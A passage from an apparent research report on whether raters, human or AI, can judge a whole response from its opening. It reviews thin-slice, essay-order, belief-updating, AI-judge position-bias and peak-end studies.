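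A short excerpt can predict an outcome without resembling the rest of the interaction. For example, a doctor's greeting might predict how satisfied the patient will be even if nothing later in the consultation resembles a greeting. An excerpt can also be typical of the whole consultation but useless for prediction, since a doctor who nods a lot in the first minute may nod a lot throughout even if nodding has nothing to do with the patient's recovery.

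The mathematics allows a wide gap between the two. If a clip and the full recording each have a correlation of r with some outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least

2r² − 1

For the average thin-slice result, where r is 0.39, the minimum correlation between the clip and the full recording is −0.70, so the two could predict the outcome equally well and still be unrelated. Even when r is 0.76, the minimum is only 0.16. Real clips usually correlate with the recording much more strongly than the minimum, but researchers have to measure representativeness separately because they can't infer it from successful prediction.

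A rater can score the opening in place of the whole response only if the opening is representative of the whole. If the developer wants to know about something outside the text, such as whether the user's problem went away, then predictive validity, or how well the score predicts that outcome, matters more.

### Which behaviours carry over from minute to minute

In 2005, Murphy tested how well short excerpts represent a whole conversation, using 50 people who each had a 15-minute conversation. One group of coders measured five behaviours in randomly chosen minutes, and another group measured them in the full conversations. After excluding the overlap between the excerpts and the full conversations, single minutes represented the rest acceptably for gestures, nods, smiles and gazing at the partner, but not for self-touch. Two minutes combined did so acceptably for all five behaviours.

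Murphy's group later analysed four more studies, using slices of 30 seconds or a minute from interactions of five to nine minutes. Gaze was the most consistent behaviour from slice to slice. Gaze, nods and smiles in the slices also matched the whole interaction moderately to strongly, but there was little evidence that gestures did, so the earlier result for gestures was not replicated. Speaking time in one slice did not predict speaking time in another slice or in the whole interaction reasonably well. This is probably because people take turns, so someone who talks through the first minute may listen during the second.

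Overall impressions can also be consistent across excerpts. Hall and colleagues had raters judge the rapport between clinician and patient in three separate minutes of 15-minute medical interviews. Ratings of the three minutes correlated at 0.60 to 0.82. Murphy and Hall caution that if the same raters watched the three clips in a row, their first impression may have carried over to the later clips.

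Researchers needed longer samples to represent what counsellors said. Carcone and colleagues coded open-ended questions, affirmations and similar remarks in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes. They concluded that six two-minute slices spread across the session, roughly half of it, were enough to represent the whole, and that four slices did only slightly worse. Caperton and colleagues put the minimum for therapists' remarks at about eight minutes of sessions that averaged 28.

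The second minute of a recording adds more than the later ones when predicting outcomes outside the recording. One analysis in Murphy and Hall's review covered five studies, six nonverbal behaviours and 33 outcomes. One-minute slices predicted the outcomes somewhat worse than the full five minutes, but two-minute slices did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues found much the same with general ratings of behaviour, where two or three minutes usually predicted as well as five.

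Short excerpts failed most clearly in a study of mothers playing with their deaf children. James, Wadnerkar and colleagues (2012), in *Thin slice sampling of video footage for mother/child interaction*, coded 18 minutes of each of seven play sessions frame by frame. They used an odds ratio to measure how strongly a behaviour by the mother was associated with a behaviour by the child close in time. Three-minute slices did not represent the full 18 minutes, and the researchers wrote that using them would have changed their conclusions considerably.

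James and colleagues' measure was unusually demanding because, unlike a count of smiles, it required two events at nearly the same time, and three minutes may contain very few such co-occurrences. They also wanted results for individual pairs, so they could not rely on errors averaging out over many families. Both difficulties also arise with text. Some flaws show only when two passages are compared, like the changing festival name in the translation study, and a rater judging one particular response has no other cases over which errors could average out.

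### First minutes and middle minutes

Murphy analysed four studies and found that slices from the middle of an interaction generally matched the whole better than those from the beginning or the end. In recordings of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, Klonek and colleagues got the best match from five-minute slices taken after the first five minutes. Researchers now often skip the start. In *How Long?*, Murphy, Ruben and colleagues (2025) measured gaze, gestures, nods and smiles in five sets of recordings, and in all five the coding began after the first minute.

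The opening of an interaction can predict outcomes such as satisfaction even when it is a poor sample of the whole. In the medical interviews, Hall and colleagues compared ratings from the first minute alone with ratings from all three minutes. The first minute predicted some outcomes much less well, but it predicted others, including the patients' own satisfaction, as well or nearly as well. Another study found that the first two minutes of technical support calls helped to predict customers' satisfaction. Two studies of job interviews and group games found that no part of the interaction predicted outcomes markedly better than the others.

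Burgess, Costantini and colleagues (2023), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Thin Slice Sampling for Parent–Infant Interactions*, give the most detailed figures on length and position. They coded five minutes of babies and their parents during play, meals and other activities, with 31 mothers in Cardiff and 14 mothers and 11 fathers in Bristol. For each type of behaviour, such as touch, posture or vocalisation, they correlated the count in a slice with the count in the full five minutes. The mean correlation was 0.81 for one-minute slices and 0.97 for four-minute slices.

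Burgess and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the overlap between each excerpt and the full session, and they warn that this may inflate them. Four minutes make up 80 percent of a five-minute session, so they would correlate with it at 0.89 even if each minute were unrelated to the others. The table compares the reported means with the values expected first if the minutes were unrelated, and then if every pair of minutes correlated at 0.57, the value that reproduces the reported 0.81 for a single minute.

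| Minutes in the slice | Reported mean | Unrelated minutes | Pairs correlate at 0.57 | Same case, slice with the remaining minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The second case closely matches the reported figures, so most of the rise from 0.81 to 0.97 can come from longer slices containing more of the session. In that case, one minute predicts the other four exactly as well as those four predict it. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the figures for single minutes vary widely, from 0.99 down to 0.00 for fathers' posture in the fourth minute.

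Among the one-minute slices, the middle minutes again matched the whole session best. Among the three- and four-minute slices, the earliest tended to match it best and the latest worst. Burgess and colleagues suggest that parents may have acted for the camera at first and lost interest later, and that tired coders may have missed more towards the end. Some of the fathers also spent part of the first minute announcing the date and the activity. An AI response can also begin uninformatively, by restating the question or promising to help. A very short opening may then contain little else, while a longer one would include enough of the answer to be useful.

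### Transcripts of science talks

Few researchers have studied thin slices of text. Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that compared lengths. Hall and colleagues divided students' two-page personal narratives into fifths, and readers judged the writer's personality from either a single fifth or everything up to a certain point. Readers judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurately from longer openings. But additional text can make judgments worse if it is misleading. Readers judged neuroticism more accurately from every opening than from the full narrative, because their judgments from the last fifth were not accurate at all.

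*The Art of Audience Engagement* (Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of a rater scoring the beginning of a response. Eighty graduate students and academics each gave two talks about their research, lasting eight to twelve minutes, to an audience in virtual reality. After discarding incomplete and poor recordings, the researchers had 128 transcripts. They cut each one to its first 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 75 percent, then had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 1.5, rate every opening and every full transcript separately. They ran each model with five prompts, giving 11,520 ratings in total.

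For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers correlated the ratings of the openings with those of the full talks. The last column below shows the correlation that overlap alone would produce if a talk's score were the sum of the scores of many equal, unrelated pieces.

| Opening shown | Average correlation with full talk | Range over ten combinations | Overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
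| 1% | 0.19 | 0.00–0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.30–0.55 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.39–0.76 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 0.72 | 0.64–0.80 | 0.87 |

Schmälzle and colleagues conclude that the first tenth of a talk, about a minute of speech, is nearly enough to judge the whole, because the correlations rise little after that. The correlation of 0.61 is well above what overlap alone would give. But the researchers left the opening in the full talk, so the figures don't show how well the first tenth predicts the rest.

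The levelling-off is also hard to interpret. If ratings simply add up the quality of the parts, an opening that contains three quarters of a talk should correlate with the full talk at well over 0.72. Perhaps the models' ratings were noisy, and the true match between openings and full talks is closer than it appears in the table. Or perhaps the last quarter, or the abrupt cut, changed the ratings, and the later text mattered more than it appears to from the flat curve. Having the models rate the same full transcripts twice would help separate these explanations.

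People played only a small part in the study. Sixty raters, in two groups, read the first 20 percent of 24 talks, because internal tests had shown that full transcripts were too hard to get through. Their average ratings correlated with the models' ratings at 0.69 (95 percent interval about 0.40 to 0.86). This supports using the models to rate openings, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the models about full talks, or that people's ratings of openings would match their ratings of full talks.

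Using the same model for both ratings may also have raised the correlations. If a model is biased toward a certain topic or style, it can rate a talk higher both when it reads the opening and when it reads the whole talk. Two separate groups of human raters would share fewer such biases, though they could still share some.

The ratings were also about rhetorical quality. The transcripts kept filler words and some repetitions, which can show within a few sentences how fluently someone speaks. A model could identify a fluent speaker from the first minute without any evidence of whether the results presented in the eighth minute were sound.

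### A speaker's manner and a text's correctness

Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that their clips worked because they conveyed "some stable quality of the teacher". A teacher who seems warm and confident at the start of a class will probably still seem so at the end. But the clips were silent, so the judges could not assess whether the teacher's statements were correct.

A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that

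score of a part = stable quality of the whole + local variation in that part

If the local variation in one part is unrelated to that in the others, the correlation between any two parts is the share of the variance that comes from the stable quality:

ρ = Var(stable) / (Var(stable) + Var(local))

In the earlier example of a response in five equal parts, the first part then correlates with the other four at

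2ρ / √(1 + 3ρ)

The correlation is 0.72 if ρ is 0.6, as it might be for tone, and 0.18 if ρ is 0.1, as it might be for factual accuracy. These values of ρ are only illustrations, but there are reasons to expect ρ to be higher for tone than for accuracy. A history answer can give the right date for a treaty in one sentence and the wrong signatory in the next, without any change in tone. The report-writing software described earlier showed a similar gap between organisation and factual accuracy.

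Correctness is partly stable across a response. A model that knows a subject well is likely to get more of its sentences right, and an early mistake can affect everything built on it. But some of the link between early and final correctness, as in the competition mathematics of the previous section, exists because some questions are harder than others. That part of the link can't help a rater choose between two responses to the same question, because the difficulty is the same for both.

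The stable part also shrinks when both responses come from the same model, as they often do when developers collect preference labels. Ambady and Rosenthal compared different teachers, whose manners varied a great deal, but two responses from one model are more like two lessons by the same teacher. If the stable quality has a variance of 0.6 across different models and the local variation has a variance of 0.4, the opening correlates with the rest at 0.72. If the stable variance is only 0.1 among one model's responses and the local variance stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.32. Ratings of openings should therefore be more useful for judging which of several models has the more appealing manner than for judging which of two responses from one model is better.

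## Essays with errors in the first half or the second

Thin-slice researchers treat the judgment of the whole recording as the standard, but that judgment may depend on the order of the material. Under a primacy effect, material counts more toward the final judgment when it comes early than when it comes late, and a recency effect is the reverse. Either effect could make the whole-response judgment unsound, which would violate the third condition for relying on an opening.

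A researcher can detect these effects only by moving the same material from one end of a text to the other. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, did this with mistakes in student essays.

### The same mistakes in a real examination

Students at Georgia's public universities had to pass a one-hour essay test. Three raters scored each essay from 1 to 4, and it passed if at least two gave it a 2 or higher.

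Gardiner chose 20 old essays that had failed or narrowly passed, and made two versions of each. One version had 16 mistakes in the first half and 3 in the second, and the other had the reverse. The mistakes included misspellings, missing commas and sentence fragments. Five people copied the 40 versions by hand onto official paper, and in the summer of 1998 these went into the stacks of real examination essays. The raters didn't know about the experiment, and none of them scored both versions of the same essay.

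| Most mistakes in | Scores of 1 | Scores of 2 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 13 | 42 | 5 | 0 | 1.87 |
| Second half | 10 | 33 | 15 | 2 | 2.15 |

The difference between the means is statistically significant (p = 0.037). Most of it comes from the higher scores: essays with a clean first half received 17 scores of 3 or 4, while the others received five. Four of the 20 essays failed in each group. A clean first half therefore raised some essays' marks without changing how many passed. With so few failures, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the pass rate.

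Thirteen mistakes moved from one half to the other between the two versions. If all mistakes in the same half lower the rating by the same amount, one in the first half lowered it by about 0.02 points more than one in the second (0.28 / 13). But Gardiner had no versions with few mistakes in both halves or many in both, so an early mistake could have lowered the rating slightly more than a late one or several times as much. Some raters may also have skipped the endings, which would produce the same result even if they weighed everything they read equally.

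### Ratings after every paragraph

In a second experiment, Gardiner had twelve experienced raters read 24 five-paragraph essays on a computer, one paragraph at a time, and give a rating after each paragraph. They could scroll back to earlier text. The rating scale had 40 points, ten for each level of the examination's scale.

The essays differed in their introductions, in whether they followed the plan announced there, and in where most of the mistakes were. The table shows the average of the published final ratings for each version of these features.

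| Feature | Version | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | States the thesis at once | 21.5 |
| Introduction | Leads up to the thesis | 22.6 |
| Organisation | Follows the announced plan | 22.6 |
| Organisation | Departs from it in paragraph 2 | 21.0 |
| Organisation | Departs from it in paragraph 4 | 22.6 |
| Mistakes | Mostly in the first half | 21.4 |
| Mistakes | Mostly in the second half | 22.8 |

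An early departure from the plan seems to have lowered scores by 1.6 points, and a late one seems to have had no effect. However, the essays with the early departure were already behind by a similar amount after the first paragraph, before the departure occurred. Each of the twelve combinations of features had its own two essays, so the effect of a feature is hard to separate from the quality of the essays that had it. The largest significant difference that Gardiner reports, 5.7 points, is between first paragraphs written to the same specification.

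The essays with more sophisticated introductions were about one point ahead both after the first paragraph and at the end. That could be a lasting first impression, or those essays may have been better.

The comparison of early and late mistakes is somewhat safer because it averages over twelve essays of each kind. Essays with early mistakes scored lower than those with late mistakes by 3.4 points after the second paragraph, 3.3 after the third, 1.6 after the fourth and 1.4 at the end, so the gap shrank by about 60 percent. It would have stayed near 3.4 points if the raters had never revised their early impressions, and it should have disappeared if they had weighed both halves equally.

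Gardiner emphasises instead that in seven of the twelve combinations, ratings didn't change significantly after the first paragraph. For example, essays with a plain introduction, early mistakes and an early departure from the plan started at 18.4 and finished at 18.7, even though most of their mistakes were in the first half. Ratings did change when essays had a sophisticated introduction and kept to their plan. They fell from 23.9 to 21.0 between the third and fourth paragraphs if the mistakes came late, and rose from 20.0 to 22.5 if the mistakes came early.

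He concludes that raters often stopped responding to new text. But a change had to reach about two points to be significant, so his count leaves out smaller adjustments, which appear in the averages.

The same figures give a rough slice-whole correlation for written text. Across the twelve combinations, the average rating after the first paragraph correlates with the average final rating at about 0.8 (95 percent interval roughly 0.5 to 0.95). This is an optimistic estimate of how well people can rate AI responses from their openings, because the same people gave both ratings and had to enter a number for the first paragraph before they saw the rest. Gardiner also describes their task in two ways, as rating the entire essay from what they had read and as rating the portion they had read, so the early ratings may mix forecasts of the whole essay with judgments of its opening.

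### Portfolios of three essays

The same twelve raters also scored portfolios of three essays supposedly written by one student. In six portfolios, one essay was much better or much worse than the other two, and its position varied between first, second and last.

The raters came close to averaging the essays. Portfolios of three weak essays had a mean score of 1.19, and portfolios of three strong ones had a mean of 2.81. If raters had simply averaged the essays, portfolios with two weak essays and a strong one would have averaged 1.73, and those with two strong essays and a weak one 2.27. The actual means were 1.86 and 2.19.

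The position of the odd essay had no significant effect. When a portfolio had one strong essay and two weak ones, two of the twelve raters gave it a failing score if the strong essay came first, one did if it came second and five did if it came last. This hints at primacy, but the numbers are small and each position had only one such portfolio.

Raters had instructions to suspend judgment until they had read the entire portfolio. Gardiner notes that raters of single essays had no instruction to weigh all parts equally, and he suggests training them to do so. He didn't test portfolios without the instruction, so its effect is unknown. Three separate essays may also be easier to average than the two halves of one essay, because a rater can give each a mental score. In an earlier study, Hamp-Lyons and Condon (1993) found that portfolio readers often decided on a score during the first or second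 of four texts.

### Why early text might weigh more

Research on first impressions goes back to experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1946. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* summarises the finding that people tend to judge a person more favourably if a description begins with good traits and ends with bad ones than if the order is reversed.

One explanation is that people interpret later information in light of what came before. A rater may see a missing comma as a slip if the first page was polished, but as another sign that the writer can't punctuate if the first page was careless. Another explanation is that attention fades, so later information has less effect.

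If fading attention causes the primacy effect, making people attend to every item should remove it. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) describes such experiments with lists of personality-trait words. Primacy generally appeared only when people rated the person described once, at the end. When they rated the person after each word, recalled the words or said them aloud, the last words had more influence. These results favour the attention explanation for word lists, but an essay gives readers more context in which to reinterpret what comes later.

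People may also stick to a judgment because they have already expressed it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* mentions a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final one. The raters in the paragraph-by-paragraph experiment entered four ratings before their final one, so the earlier ratings may have had a similar effect.

A reader could also have good reason to expect less of the rest of a response after a weak opening. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, 2021) asked people to judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant with a known interest in one answer showed them a single stick. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When the stick supported the contestant's claim only weakly, these people moved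 against the claim, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others averaged 50.1.

By the same reasoning, someone who expects writers to put their best material first will take a mediocre opening as a sign that nothing better follows. They will be right only if the writer or model does put its best material first.

### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a model of when early evidence dominates and when late evidence does. A person's belief C lies between 0 and 1 and changes with each new piece of evidence:

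C_k = C_{k−1} + w_k × (s(e_k) − R)

Here s(e_k) is how strongly the kth piece of evidence supports the belief, R is a reference point, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. In one version of the model, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight is C_{k−1} for negative evidence and 1 − C_{k−1} for positive evidence. The model therefore predicts that the same piece of contrary evidence lowers a belief more when people hold it more firmly. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to investigate this prediction in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*.

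Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5 that an essay is good, and that the essay's strong half has a value of +0.5 and its weak half −0.5. If the strong half comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

| Order of the halves | Start | After the first half | After the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, then weak | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
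| Weak, then strong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The essay that ends well gets the better judgment, which is a recency effect. Order makes no difference if both halves are good. Positive evidence of strength 0.5 removes half of the remaining distance to 1, and evidence of strength 0.2 removes a fifth, so a belief that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.8 in either order.

Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe a model of belief updating that predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that order would not matter in either case under Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model experimentally and found recency with mixed evidence. The effect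 was larger when the pieces of evidence differed more in value, and it remained significant after training.

Those predictions assume that people update after each piece. Hogarth and Einhorn expected that people who give one judgment at the end of a short, simple series may instead start from the first item and make a single adjustment for all the others. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. When the material is too complex to hold in mind, people update piece by piece even if nobody asks for intermediate ratings, which again leads to recency. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new evidence, so w_k shrinks and early items gain weight.

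The essay experiments support this model only in part. Raters in the real examination gave one score at the end and showed primacy. The model can explain this if they started from the first half or became less attentive, but it could also have explained recency if they had found the essays complex.

The paragraph-by-paragraph experiment is a better test of the model, which clearly predicts recency when people rate mixed evidence after each piece. Essays with late mistakes should have finished below those with early mistakes, but they finished 1.4 points above. That gap equals 0.14 points on the examination's scale, half the 0.28 found in the real examination. Rating after each paragraph may have weakened primacy, which would fit the model, but the raters and essays also differed. The portfolio raters gave one score at the end and showed no clear order effect.

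Results are also mixed when people judge whether one event causes another. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* lists earlier experiments that found primacy, recency or no effect. A developer therefore can't assume that raters of AI responses will favour the beginning, and would have to test them with the same kind of text and instructions.

### Agreement without accuracy

If raters give too much weight to the beginning, a rating of the opening will agree more closely with a rating of the whole, but neither rating will be more accurate.

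Suppose the two halves of a response vary independently and equally in quality, and a sound judgment would weigh them equally. Some raters see only the first half and judge it perfectly. Others see everything but give the first half a weight of w and the second half 1 − w. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is then

w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

The table also compares each set of ratings with the true quality of the response, meaning the equal average of its halves.

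| Weight on the first half (w) | Opening rating with whole rating | Whole rating with true quality | Opening rating with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

When w rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the agreement between the ratings rises from 0.71 to 0.92, but the raters who saw the second half become worse at using it. A developer who looked only at the agreement would wrongly conclude that raters hardly need the second half.

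Correcting for overlap removes this problem only if the people who rate the remainder haven't read the opening, but the remainder may make little sense on its own.

Developers can also move material, as in the essay experiment. If an answer consists of several independent suggestions, they can put the weakest one first for one group of raters and last for another. A difference in the ratings would show an order effect without anyone having to rate a fragment.

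Raters should sometimes give parts of a response unequal weight. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, the first sentence may contain all they need, so it should count for more than a closing paragraph of background. But this doesn't justify unequal weighting by the essay raters, since a misspelling is just as wrong in the last paragraph as in the first.

### Order effects in AI judges

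The best-known order effect in AI judges concerns which of two responses comes first. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in six languages, the judges on average favoured the first response in every language and on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias but doesn't show how a judge weighs the beginning of a single response against its end.

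Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment to test the effect of trait order. He gave three models 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. When GPT-4o had to choose between them, it picked the candidate whose good traits came first in 65.5 percent of pairs and the other in 31 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash had no overall preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose.

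The models then rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave both candidates in a pair the same score. When the scores differed, all three models more often favoured the candidate whose good traits came last. Gemini did so in 59 percent of pairs and favoured the other candidate in 1.5 percent. GPT-4o therefore tended to give more weight to early traits in one format and to late traits in the other. These models are old, and a list of six adjectives is much simpler than a chatbot's response.

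A judge may also find mistakes more easily in some parts of a text than in others. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on financial documents containing errors. The models detected errors best near the end, less well at the beginning and worst in the middle. A judge with this pattern could give a good score to a response with a serious mistake halfway through, even if it would have penalised the same mistake heavily elsewhere.

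Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) ran the closest AI counterpart to the examination experiment in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They changed one sentence in a Wikipedia passage by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. They put up to nine sentences before that sentence and up to nine after. Seven models then scored how similar the altered passage was to the original, from 0 to 100. If position didn't matter, a change in the first half would lower the score as much as a change in the second.

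When the surrounding sentences came from the same article, most models penalised early changes by at most about one point more than late ones. The difference reached 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 6.0 for Google's Gemma 4. Both showed this bias even in passages of five sentences or fewer, so the length of the text is unlikely to be the cause. The three newer GPT-5.6 models had little bias, which suggests that AI judges need not have it. But the models were scoring similarity to an original, and a judge that weighs changes evenly in that task might still give the opening too much weight when it scores quality.

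The bias also depended on the instructions. The original prompt described what scores in each quarter of the scale meant. When Aksoy and colleagues removed those descriptions, Gemma's bias on sentences with an inserted "not" fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. A developer who rewords a judge's instructions would therefore need to test the judge for primacy bias again.

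## Films and medical procedures judged by their peak and end

Gardiner's essay raters gave early mistakes more weight than late ones. Psychologists have found that people's overall judgments of past experiences instead follow the most intense moment and the last moment, a pattern they call the peak-end rule. If people judge AI responses in the same way, a rating of the opening will often leave out the parts that determine the rating of the whole. Like a primacy effect, the rule could also make the rating of the whole unsound.

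### Film clips rated second by second

The rule first appeared in judgments of other people's discomfort. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, describe an experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which participants read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10. Someone had supposedly made these ratings every five minutes while, for example, listening to loud drilling. A simple score predicted how bad participants thought each episode was:

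peak-end score = (most intense rating + last rating) / 2

The average of the peak and final discomfort accounted for 94 percent of the variance in participants' judgments, and the length of the episode accounted for only 3 percent more. Participants judged the series 2-5-8 to be worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second contains all the discomfort of the first plus another five minutes. The peak-end average is 8 for the first series and 6 for the second.

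Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested whether people judge their own experiences in this way. They showed 32 students six pleasant film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each clip. Students moved a slider while watching to show how good or bad they felt, and after each clip they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

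Tripling the length of the pleasant clips barely changed the average rating, which was 49.7 for short versions and 52.9 for long ones. Long versions of the unpleasant clips got worse ratings (65.3 for discomfort, against 55.2 for short versions), but students had also felt worse by the end of them. The table shows how well different measures predicted each student's overall ratings, averaged over students.

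| Measure | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Last ten seconds | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end combined | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, controlling for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The last row shows what Fredrickson and Kahneman call duration neglect, meaning that an experience's length has little or no effect on the overall judgment beyond its effect on how people feel from moment to moment.

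The evidence for a special role of the ending is weaker. For unpleasant clips, the last ten seconds added almost nothing once the peak was known (a partial correlation of 0.04). The researchers deliberately chose clips whose content hardly changed, so the peak, the end and the average were similar, and they report that the average added no new information. The study also provides little evidence about beginnings, because the slider started at neutral for every clip and the first few seconds mostly recorded students moving it to where they wanted it.

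### Cold water for 60 or 90 seconds

The best-known demonstration compared two experiences with the same beginning and different endings. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 men hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree. Discomfort was about 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 14 after the first minute of both trials. It fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which most of the men still found unpleasant.

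The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points, 17 chose the longer one. The other 11 men split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

A person who judged only the first minute, however carefully, would have had no reason to prefer either trial, because the preference came entirely from what followed.

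The result is hard to explain if people add up their discomfort, since the longer trial contained more of it. But the extra half minute was milder than the rest, which lowered the longer trial's average discomfort, so people may have been judging by the average rather than by the peak and the end. The average also falls in the drilling example, from 5 for 2-5-8 to 4.75 for 2-5-8-4.

### A randomised trial of colonoscopy

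Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a random half of the patients, doctors left the camera's tip resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This prolonged the procedure but made its last minutes less painful. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute and later rated the total discomfort on a ten-centimetre line.

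Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 with the gentler ending and 2.5 without it. Remembered discomfort averaged 4.4 with the gentler ending and 4.9 without it. Patients who had the gentler ending were somewhat more likely to come back for another colonoscopy (53 against 48 percent), but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings.

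The trial assigned the gentler ending at random, so it is good evidence that an ending can change how people judge the whole. Remembered discomfort fell by 0.5 points while average pain fell by only 0.2, so the last minutes may have weighed more in memory than in the average. That comparison is uncertain because the two scales differ and the 95 percent interval around the 0.5 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. No group had a gentler beginning, so the trial can't show whether endings matter more than beginnings.

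The researchers also report how pain at different stages correlated with remembered discomfort:

| Pain measure | Correlation with remembered discomfort |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.56 |
| Peak | 0.44 |
| Middle three minutes | 0.40 |
| Last three minutes | 0.33 |
| First three minutes | 0.32 |
| Duration of procedure | 0.10 |

The average pain rating predicted patients' final judgments best, and ratings from the first three minutes predicted them as well as ratings from the last three. The procedures lasted about 27 minutes on average, so ratings from roughly the first ninth modestly predicted the final judgment. The prediction may be weaker for an outside rater, because each patient gave both the early and final ratings, and some people give high pain ratings throughout.

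### The peak-end score against the simple average

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from research on the peak-end rule. The peak-end score correlated with people's overall judgments at 0.58 (95 percent interval 0.49 to 0.66), and duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end effect was also stronger than the effect of the first episode.

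That comparison slightly favors the peak-end score, which uses two moments, while the beginning is only one. In the earlier example of five equal, unrelated parts, one part correlates with the whole at 0.45, but the mean of any two correlates at 0.63. A score based on two moments would therefore correlate with the whole more strongly than the beginning would, even if people gave no special weight to peaks or endings.

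Alaybek and colleagues also found that the peak-end effect was about as strong as the effect of the simple average. This makes the peak-end rule an efficient shortcut for a researcher who can measure only two moments. But to show that people give those moments extra weight, a researcher has to check whether the peak and end predict anything the average doesn't.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,889 people reported several times a day for four weeks how happy they felt. Afterwards, everyone rated how happy they were in general. Some also rated how happy they had been over the four weeks, and others estimated the average of their own reports. The table shows how much of the variance in these answers their earlier reports explained.

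| Final question | Average of reports alone | With happiest and last reports added |
|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Estimated average of own reports | 54.9% | 55.1% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. The last report on its own correlated with general happiness at 0.51, but it also correlated with the average at 0.63. When the researchers included all three measures, the average had a standardised weight of 0.52, and the happiest and last reports had weights of about 0.13 and 0.14.

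The wording of the question also mattered. When people estimated their average happiness, neither the happiest report nor the last one detectably affected their estimate, although the happiest day and the happiest week still did. A developer who wants raters to weigh every part of a response might get closer to that by asking them to, as Gardiner's portfolio instructions did. This would need testing, because four weeks of life are very different from two minutes of reading.

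### Pleasant experiences and endings that don't feel like endings

The peak-end rule seems to hold less well for pleasant experiences. Mah and Bernstein (2019) ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 to try to replicate earlier results, and found little evidence for the rule (*No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*).

Most AI responses contain both good and bad parts, so experiments on mixed experiences are more relevant. Li and Lapate showed 60 students sequences of four to seven very short clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. They found a peak-end effect, driven mainly by the unpleasant moments, but no duration neglect. The end had more influence in longer sequences. If the same holds for text, the worst paragraph is more likely than the best to be a rater's peak, and the ending may matter more in a long response than in a short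 one.

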